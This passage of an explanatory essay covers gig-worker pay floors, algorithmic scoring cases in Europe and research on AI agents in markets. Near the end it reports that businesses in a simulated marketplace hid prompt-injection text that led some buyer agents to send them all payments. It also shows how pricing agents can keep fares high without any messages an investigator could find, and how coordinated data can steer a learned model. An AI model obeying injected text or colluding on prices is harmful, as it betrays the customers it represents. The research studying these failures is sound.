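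The rate per mile has its own divisor, 68.5%, because drivers have a passenger for a larger share of their miles than of their minutes. As a result, the new rates raised the minimum for a slow trip of 3 miles in 30 minutes by about 9%, from $21.56 to $23.49, but raised it for a fast trip of 15 miles in the same time by only about 1%, from $37.89 to $38.38. Drivers who can choose their trips therefore have somewhat less reason to wait for long, fast ones.

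A fixed divisor removes the reward for lockouts, but also drivers' automatic protection against longer waits. If utilisation fell from 53.3% to 48%, the time-based part of a driver's hourly pay would fall by 10% and stay there until the commission voted to change the rate. In the meantime, extra idle drivers would cost the companies nothing. The city's cap on vehicle licences limits growth in the number of drivers, although companies can still sign up drivers who rent a licensed car.

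The minimum has been $1.283 a mile and 68.1 cents a minute since March 2026, according to the commission's *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026), so the sample trip now pays at least $30.05. The dispute is now about the other option Uber mentioned in 2024, removing drivers altogether. A city law passed in 2026 generally prohibits large ride-hailing companies from swiftly dismissing a driver without just cause or a genuine economic reason. Reuters' *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026) reports that the two companies sued in June, arguing that the law would force them to keep dangerous drivers. A federal court blocked the law, and unions have asked an appeals court to revive it, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*. By November, Uber, Instacart and Amazon were also suing over a similar law for delivery workers, according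 to Lebowitz (2026), in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*.

### Paying couriers for waiting

New York extended minimum pay to restaurant couriers in December 2023, at $17.96 an hour before tips. The rate reached $22.13 in April 2026, according to the City of New York's *Major Victory for NYC Delivery Workers* (2026). It accounts for the time couriers spend logged in and waiting, so an idle courier costs the company money.

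The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection compared the first quarter of 2024 with the same quarter of 2023. Couriers' hourly earnings, including tips, rose 64%, and deliveries rose about 8%. The comparison has no control group, so it can't show whether deliveries would have grown faster without the floor. The earnings figures also exclude people who could no longer get onto the apps.

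Access did become harder, as companies limited how many couriers could log in at once and many couriers had to book shifts in advance or keep checking for an opening. Uber Eats and DoorDash also moved the request for a tip to after checkout, when fewer customers tip. The department later estimated that the tipping change had cost couriers more than $550 million. Since January 2026, the city has required apps to offer customers the chance to tip at or before checkout.

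### Paying couriers for each delivery

Seattle's pay standard, in force since January 13, 2024, covers only the time and distance between accepting an order and completing it. The company must pay 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, or $5 if that is more. The City of Seattle's *SMC 8.37 Data Report* explains that the rate per minute is set above the minimum wage to make up for unpaid time between orders. But the rate is fixed, so the company pays nothing extra when workers wait longer for their next order.

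An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, measured the effects with data from Gridwise, whose app lets gig workers combine their records from several platforms. The data cover roughly one in ten platform drivers in Washington State. They used records from August 2023 to July 2024 to compare couriers who had worked mainly in Seattle before the law with couriers who had worked elsewhere in the state. They left out Seattle's suburbs when classifying couriers, because people there could easily switch to city orders. The two groups' earnings had moved in parallel before the law, which makes it more plausible that they would have kept doing so without it.

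The main results concern couriers who had been making more than about 20 deliveries a month.

| | Before the law | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.87 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | $5.12 | −$1.51 |
| Total pay per delivery | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries per active month | about 133 | −26% |
| Wait between deliveries | 6–7 min | about +5 min |

Total pay includes the adjustments companies make afterward when a delivery takes longer than predicted. The effects on pay understate what happened inside Seattle, because these couriers made about half of their deliveries outside the city. On deliveries in Seattle, average base pay rose from $5.37 to $12.52.

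The drop in deliveries almost exactly offset the higher pay per delivery. Before the law, a courier who made 100 deliveries a month at $10.37 each earned $1,037. After it, 74 deliveries at $13.93 came to $1,031. Monthly earnings rose in the first month, before the number of deliveries fell, and then returned to their old level. Uber drivers' gains from higher fares had faded in much the same way.

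An and colleagues found no sign that couriers were working less for the same money, which would still have been a benefit. Hours on the apps didn't clearly change, though the estimates are imprecise. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, where the data allow a direct measure, utilisation (the share of time on the app between accepting an order and dropping it off) fell by 11 percentage points to about 65%. Couriers also travelled at least a quarter of a mile further between deliveries, at their own expense.

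The fixed allowance for waiting covered a smaller share of waiting time as utilisation fell. At 44 cents a minute, an hour of paid time is worth $26.40. That works out to about $20 for each hour on the app at 76% utilisation and about $17 at 65%. Mileage pay and tips are extra.

### Where the money went

DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats added a fee of about $5 to Seattle orders, and total deliveries in the data fell compared with the rest of the state. Tips fell on every app, but most on Uber Eats and Instacart, which had stopped customers from tipping at checkout. Monthly base pay rose despite fewer deliveries, so lost tips account for the rest of the gain that workers did not receive.

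Newcomers also took a larger share of the work. Within three months, couriers who had started after the law were making most of the deliveries in Seattle, while elsewhere in the state established couriers still made twice as many as newcomers. An and colleagues treat this as evidence that easy entry offset the raise. That evidence is suggestive at best, because newcomers made about as many deliveries in Seattle as elsewhere, relative to the size of each market, while established couriers' deliveries fell. The law may not have attracted any more new couriers than usual; they may have kept joining as the market shrank.

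In An and colleagues' model, a floor on pay per delivery raises couriers' earnings only if something limits entry and orders fall by a smaller percentage than pay rises. Without a limit on entry, new couriers keep joining until driving pays no better than other work. If pay per delivery rises by 10% and orders fall by 15%, couriers together earn 6.5% less.

New York's ride-hailing market probably comes closer to meeting both. The city restricts vehicle licences. A study of its 2019 pay floor, cited by An and colleagues, found that a 1% rise in price reduced trips by 0.68%. At that rate, a 10% price rise would increase total fares by about 2.5%. The increase doesn't guarantee drivers a gain, since the platform can take a larger cut or lock them out.

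An and colleagues raise the possibility that the companies were also trying to get Seattle's law repealed. A conspicuous fee and the loss of upfront tipping would turn customers and couriers against the law, even if these changes reduced profits for a while. They note that the long-term effects could then differ from those in the first six months. If the apps had kept their tipping screens unchanged, couriers might have gained overall from the law.

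Garin, Kovak and An's summary for a general audience, *Seattle passed a law to pay gig workers more and it backfired* (2026), has a title that overstates their result. They estimate that regular couriers' monthly earnings did not change. Occasional couriers may have gained as much as 30%, but from such a low base that they could not distinguish the increase from chance.

New York's delivery rule makes idle time expensive for the company, so couriers wait to get onto the app. Couriers in Seattle wait for orders after they log on, because under that city's rule idle time costs the company nothing.

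### What European cases revealed about scoring

Pay floors still let companies decide how to rank workers. In Europe, courts and regulators have forced companies to explain parts of their rankings, usually because a union or a group of workers complained.

An early case concerned Deliveroo in Italy, where couriers booked the following week's shifts every Monday. The highest-ranked couriers could start booking at 11 a.m., others at 3 p.m. and the rest at 5 p.m., by which time the best shifts had often gone. Deliveroo ranked couriers by reliability, which fell when a courier missed a booked shift without cancelling at least 24 hours ahead, and by how often they worked at peak times, on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings.

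On December 31, 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system for scoring couriers was indirectly discriminatory. The software treated a courier who was ill or on strike the same as one who had overslept. A strike on a Saturday evening could lower both scores, although Italian law protects the right to strike. Deliveroo did make exceptions for some injuries and for app failures, so the court concluded that the company could consider a courier's reasons when it wanted to. The court awarded €50,000 to the unions that had sued. Deliveroo had already abandoned the system, and it never fully explained to the court how it calculated the scores.

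The ranking probably helped Deliveroo staff its busy hours. The company could still pursue that objective after the ruling, but not with a measure that ignored why couriers were absent. Recording the reasons has a drawback too, since couriers then have to disclose an illness or prove that they were on strike.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. European data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about important decisions that software makes about them without real human involvement. The court held that this right covered assigning trips and calculating fares and pay, because both affect drivers' income. It held that the right also covered Uber's dismissal of several drivers for alleged fraud, because it found that staff had played little more than a symbolic role.

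The Ola case revealed that the company assigned drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, and used the profile when allocating trips. The court ordered the company to explain how these worked and rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding the information entirely. Companies did not always comply with such orders. A lower court later imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber for failing to do so in the dismissal cases.

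Italy's data-protection authority could demand records itself. It investigated Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, and fined it €2.6 million in 2021. Foodinho ranked couriers by an "excellence score", which determined who could book shifts first. The score combined customer and restaurant ratings with the courier's deliveries and work at busy times. Couriers who refused orders or were slow to accept them could lose priority. In 2024 the authority fined the company another €5 million. It found that the app had sent couriers' locations to other companies, sometimes even when the couriers were not working.

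These cases confirm some of what drivers and couriers had inferred from experience, such as that refusing an order could count against them. They show more about the algorithms' inputs than about the results, so an auditor would still need the companies' records to work out how much a lower score reduced a courier's pay.

### Rules for the software itself

The EU's Platform Work Directive makes some of this disclosure routine, so workers no longer need to sue for it. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put it into national law. Platforms must now have a human make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. They must give reasons in writing and, if the worker asks for a review, reply within two weeks. At least every two years, they must also assess how their automated systems affect workers and involve workers' representatives in the assessment.

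The directive bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collecting data while they are not working, or using personal data to predict whether they will join a union or go on strike. Its safety provisions, which apply to employees, prohibit automated systems that put them under undue pressure or endanger their health. China's rules on delivery deadlines also address pressure on workers.

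The directive could bring more workers under existing pay floors, though it doesn't set one itself. Member states must presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees are generally entitled to the national minimum wage where there is one. The platform would then have a reason to limit idle hours, as in New York, so access to shifts will be worth measuring along with pay.

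The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on June 12, 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). The treaty, Convention No. 193, covers pay, safety, social security and algorithmic management. It applies to self-employed workers as well as employees (Eurofound, *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193*, 2026), so a platform can't avoid it by classifying its drivers as contractors. Like other ILO conventions, it binds only the countries that ratify it.

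## Theory and experiments with AI agents in markets

Most of these laws and rulings concern software that one company runs for a whole market. Some of the evidence on dispatch should also apply to AI agents that shop, negotiate or set prices for a single person or firm, because people respond to those agents too. Researchers have analysed the shared problems mathematically and run experimental markets in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, trade.

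### Models that change their own data

A traffic forecast changes the traffic, because drivers who see it take other roads. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. A company that retrains such a model on recent data learns partly from the effects of its previous model, as the Chinese delivery platforms did when couriers rushed to meet their deadlines.

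Let $\theta$ be the model's setting, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the data people generate when the model runs with that setting, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ the error or cost on a data point $z$. The average cost, once people have responded, is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

The optimal setting makes this as small as possible. Retraining does something simpler. It takes the latest data as given and finds the best setting for them:

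$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

A setting is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, but a stable setting can still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a one-variable example in which retraining settles on the worst setting available.

Their formula can describe an invented suburb where a ride-hailing platform can station up to 16 cars. Every two cars attract three regular riders. Each rider spends $1 an evening for every car stationed there, because more cars mean shorter waits. Stationing $n$ cars costs $n^2$ dollars, since each extra car comes from further away. Every month, the software treats the current number of riders as fixed and chooses the most profitable number of cars, which is half the number of riders.

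| Month | Cars | Profit the software expects | Riders after they respond | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – | 24 | $128 |
| 2 | 12 | $144 | 18 | $72 |
| 3 | 9 | $81 | 13.5 | $40.50 |
| 4 | 6.75 | $45.56 | 10.1 | $22.78 |

Each cut in the number of cars looks profitable if the number of riders stays the same. With 24 riders, going from 16 cars to 12 should raise profit from $128 to $144, but waits get longer, six riders leave, and profit falls to $72. The cuts continue until almost no cars or riders remain. Zero cars is a stable setting because sending a car where nobody requests one would not raise profit. Software that accounted for the riders' response would have kept all 16 cars.

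The result depends on how strongly riders respond. If each car attracted less than one rider, the service would lose money at any size and the platform would be right to close it. With between one and two riders per car, retraining leads the platform to close a service that is worth expanding. With more than two, retraining leads it to add cars.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model converges to a single stable setting if people respond weakly enough to its predictions. If they respond more strongly, retraining may never settle. For example, a map might forecast a shortage of drivers in one area one evening, and so many drivers might go there that the shortage disappears. A forecast based on that evening would show no shortage, so drivers would stay away the next time and the shortage would return.

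Some of the methods surveyed in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) slow retraining to prevent large jumps. In the suburb, that would only delay the closure. Miller and colleagues instead propose estimating how people respond and using that estimate to choose the setting. The platform would try several numbers of cars and keep each until riders had adjusted. That could be slow, since drivers' hourly earnings took about two months to settle after Uber changed its fares.

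The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same response. Drivers who have learned to log off together no longer respond to a surge rule as they did a year earlier, so the platform's estimate can go out of date even if its software stays the same.

Accounting for a forecast's effect on behaviour doesn't necessarily benefit the people whose behaviour is being predicted, either. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, adapted here to drivers, drivers would accept 70% of good trips and 30% of poor ones if there were no forecast. A forecast above 50% raises acceptance and one below 50% lowers it, in each case by a quarter of the forecast's distance from 50%, perhaps because the forecast affects how the app presents the trip. For good trips, retraining settles on a forecast of 76.7%, which matches the resulting acceptance rate. A forecast of 90% is wrong, since drivers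 then accept 80%, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.170 instead of 0.179. The higher forecast pushes acceptance closer to certainty, where individual decisions are easier to predict, so the optimal model makes people more predictable if the objective is accuracy.

### Small groups and learned rules

The people in these models respond individually. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) instead ask how large a group must be to steer a machine-learning model by changing its members' data together. In their main example, freelancers add a rare mark, such as an unusual character, to their résumés and label those résumés with a skill they want the software to recognise. They succeed if the software later assigns that skill to any résumé with the mark.

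For software that learns perfectly, the success rate is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the group's share of the data, and $\xi$ is the share of other people's résumés that already carry the mark. $\Delta$, which is at most 1, measures how strongly those marked résumés point to a different skill. If 1 in 10,000 of the other résumés has the mark and $\Delta$ is 1, a group that supplies 0.1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time. If 1 in 100 has it, the group needs about 9% of the data for the same guarantee. The group only has to outnumber the others who use the same mark.

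Hardt and colleagues tested this with nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelance platform and more than 2,000 training runs of a small language model. They inserted a rarely used dash every 20 words and changed the skill label. Altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés this way was enough to control the model's output reliably. When they changed only the text, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill. Even then, the model listed the skill but did not consistently rank it first.

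The researchers altered the résumés themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that freelancers could organise this. The company in the model also accepts all data unchanged, but a real one could delete unusual characters once it noticed them. Free-riding may be less of a problem than in #DeclineNow, though, because a freelancer who leaves out the mark gets nothing from it.

Sigg and colleagues argue that a group has less leverage over a fixed rule than over a learned one. Each refusal in #DeclineNow raised the pay for one order but left DoorDash's rule unchanged. The altered résumés, by contrast, change how the model handles every marked résumé after them.

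Some learned systems are harder to steer than this. Lyft's estimate of what a driver can expect to earn from a given place averages the records of many drivers, and a driver can't attach a rare mark to a trip. If 0.5% of the drivers in Oakland produced records with no earnings, an average of $225 would fall by about a dollar. A fixed rule can also be vulnerable where a group is concentrated, as drivers were in the lot at Reagan National.

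Groups can also interfere with each other. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, repeated the résumé experiment with two groups that wanted different labels. In some tests, groups that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone succeeded about 25% of the time when both acted. In one case they had chosen different characters, but the software that converts text into numbers for the model treated the two as identical. Neither group could have known this without access to the software. Groups that used different characters to promote the same label did not noticeably reduce each other's success.

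The same researchers simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who changed their film ratings to promote or demote particular films. Two promoting groups helped each other, as did two demoting groups, but a promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other even when their members had very different tastes. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) develops a theory of how such results depend on the groups' sizes and how well their aims align. This creates a practical difficulty for platforms, because a change in a model's behaviour may come from several campaigns at once, with a combined effect that none of the organisers intended.

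### When people can misstate what they want

A system that serves several parties has to find out what each of them wants. A single user has good reason to be honest, because they benefit when the system understands them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise the combined benefit of several people, which may give each of them a reason to mislead it.

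Suppose delivery software asks a customer, a courier and a restaurant to each divide ten points among three plans, and chooses the plan with the highest total.

| Plan | Customer | Courier | Restaurant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a courier at once | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Send one when the food is ready | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Combine with another order | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

If everyone is honest, the courier goes when the food is ready. But the customer can put all ten points on the first plan, which raises its total to 14 and lowers the second plan's to 8. The customer then gets a plan worth 6 to them instead of 4, while the true combined benefit falls from 12 to 10. If all three put ten points on their favourite, the plans tie and the totals don't show which is the best compromise.

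A better scoring rule can't fully solve this. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which shows that if a method doesn't use chance and each person always has a best strategy whatever the others do, the method must either let one person decide or limit the choice to two outcomes.

Their remedy is to have people first make some decisions themselves and live with the results. The software learns from those choices and then acts for everybody. Suppose a courier's favourite plan is worth 6 to them and the second-best is worth 3. Each time the courier pretends to prefer the second-best, they lose 3. Influencing one later decision can gain them at most 6, so they never benefit from pretending more than twice. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up with the same main title, show that people reveal their preferences straightforwardly if they earn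 a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions.

Dispatch software rarely meets that condition, because it makes so many decisions that a worker could mislead it for a week and profit for months. Choices also show which option somebody likes best, but not by how much. The July 2020 paper proves that with several people, software that learns only their favourites can keep choosing a poor compromise however long it runs. The paper proposes a method that leads people to reveal their full ranking, but even a full ranking doesn't show how much they prefer one option to another.

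The same problem affects the training of language models. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one rater who lies strategically can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that, with $k$ raters, any method that removes the incentive to lie achieves in the worst case at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit, or 10% for ten raters.

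These are worst cases, and the researchers propose a compromise based on the median. If three raters want a feature at levels 2, 5 and 6, the mean is 4.3 and the median is 5. If the third claims to want 60, the mean jumps to 22.3 but the median stays at 5. Their guarantees hold only if the system can adjust each feature independently. A dispatch program can't do this, because keeping more drivers idle shortens riders' waits but also reduces each driver's trips.

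### Language models as buyers and sellers

Dispatch software weighs everyone's interests in a single calculation, whereas in a market of AI agents, each agent can represent one party and bargain with the others in ordinary language. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market of this kind built at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 agents represented customers and 300 represented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The agents could search, send messages, make offers and pay.

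Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that met all the requirements was worth twice the items' average price, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If the items cost $20 on average, a customer who paid $18 for the right order gained $22, while one who paid $18 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they wanted lost $18. The researchers told the shopping agents to meet every requirement at the lowest price.

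When the software gave each agent the three businesses that matched best, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible overall result for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, but still beat a simple rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored the extras.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates its ability. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

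The agents also strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first of three offers 60% to 100% of the time, and the third almost never. This doesn't harm the customer if the offers are equally good. If a later offer is cheaper, the agent has failed to follow its instructions, and businesses have more reason to answer quickly than to cut prices.

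Lyft's matching program finds the assignment with the highest total weight, so if the result is bad, the engineers can look for the fault in the weights. By contrast, Bansal and colleagues gave their agents a clear objective, but the agents did not reliably pursue it. So a designer who uses language models has to check their behaviour as well as their instructions.

Conversation also creates new ways to cheat. Drivers misled surge pricing by logging off, while businesses in the simulation could write false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards or reviews. Some used prompt injection, hiding text in the description that was written to look like instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent all their payments to businesses that used prompt injection.

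These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The market was also static, so businesses could not learn that speed helped them and change their behaviour. The experiment therefore could not detect effects that appear only after people adapt, which included many of the largest effects on the ride-hailing and delivery platforms.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* used real people and real belongings. For one week, the company ran a marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office. In December 2025, its model Claude interviewed them about what they might sell or like to buy. Claude agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings and made the deals. One aim was to find out whether stronger models would have an advantage over weaker ones.

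When the goods are real, people can judge a deal for themselves, so researchers don't have to assume what it was worth to them. However, employees spending their company's money have less at stake than a courier who depends on the next order. Whether stronger models get better deals matters more for agents that represent one side than for dispatch, because drivers on the same platform face the same software, whereas a customer who can afford a better agent might get better prices than one who can't.

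### Agents that set prices

Competing sellers can also use agents to set prices. Bansal and colleagues cite *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, a 2024 study by Yannai Gonczarowski, Ran Shorrer and Sara Fish, in a group of experiments with pairs of agents that showed behaviour including collusion.

Pricing agents can have a reason to keep prices high even if nobody tells them to cooperate. Suppose two ride-hailing companies each use an agent to choose a daily fare of $10 or $14, and each agent's only objective is to maximise profit over five days. If both charge $14, each company makes $70 a day. If one charges $10 while the other charges $14, the cheaper company makes $90 and the other makes $10. If both charge $10, each makes $50.

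An agent that undercuts its rival on the first day gains $20 that day. If the rival then charges $10 for the other four days, the first company makes $90 + 4 × $50 = $290, compared with $350 if both had stayed at $14. An agent that expects this response keeps its fare high until near the end, and if there is no fixed last day, it may never have a reason to lower the fare. Riders then pay $4 more per trip, even though each agent has only done what its owner asked.

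Pricing agents face incentives similar to those of two drivers deciding whether to log off together, but the agents can coordinate more easily. The drivers at Reagan National had to trust one another and meet in a parking lot, where a television crew could film them. Two pricing agents need only each other's fares to coordinate, so an investigator who searched for messages between them might find none.
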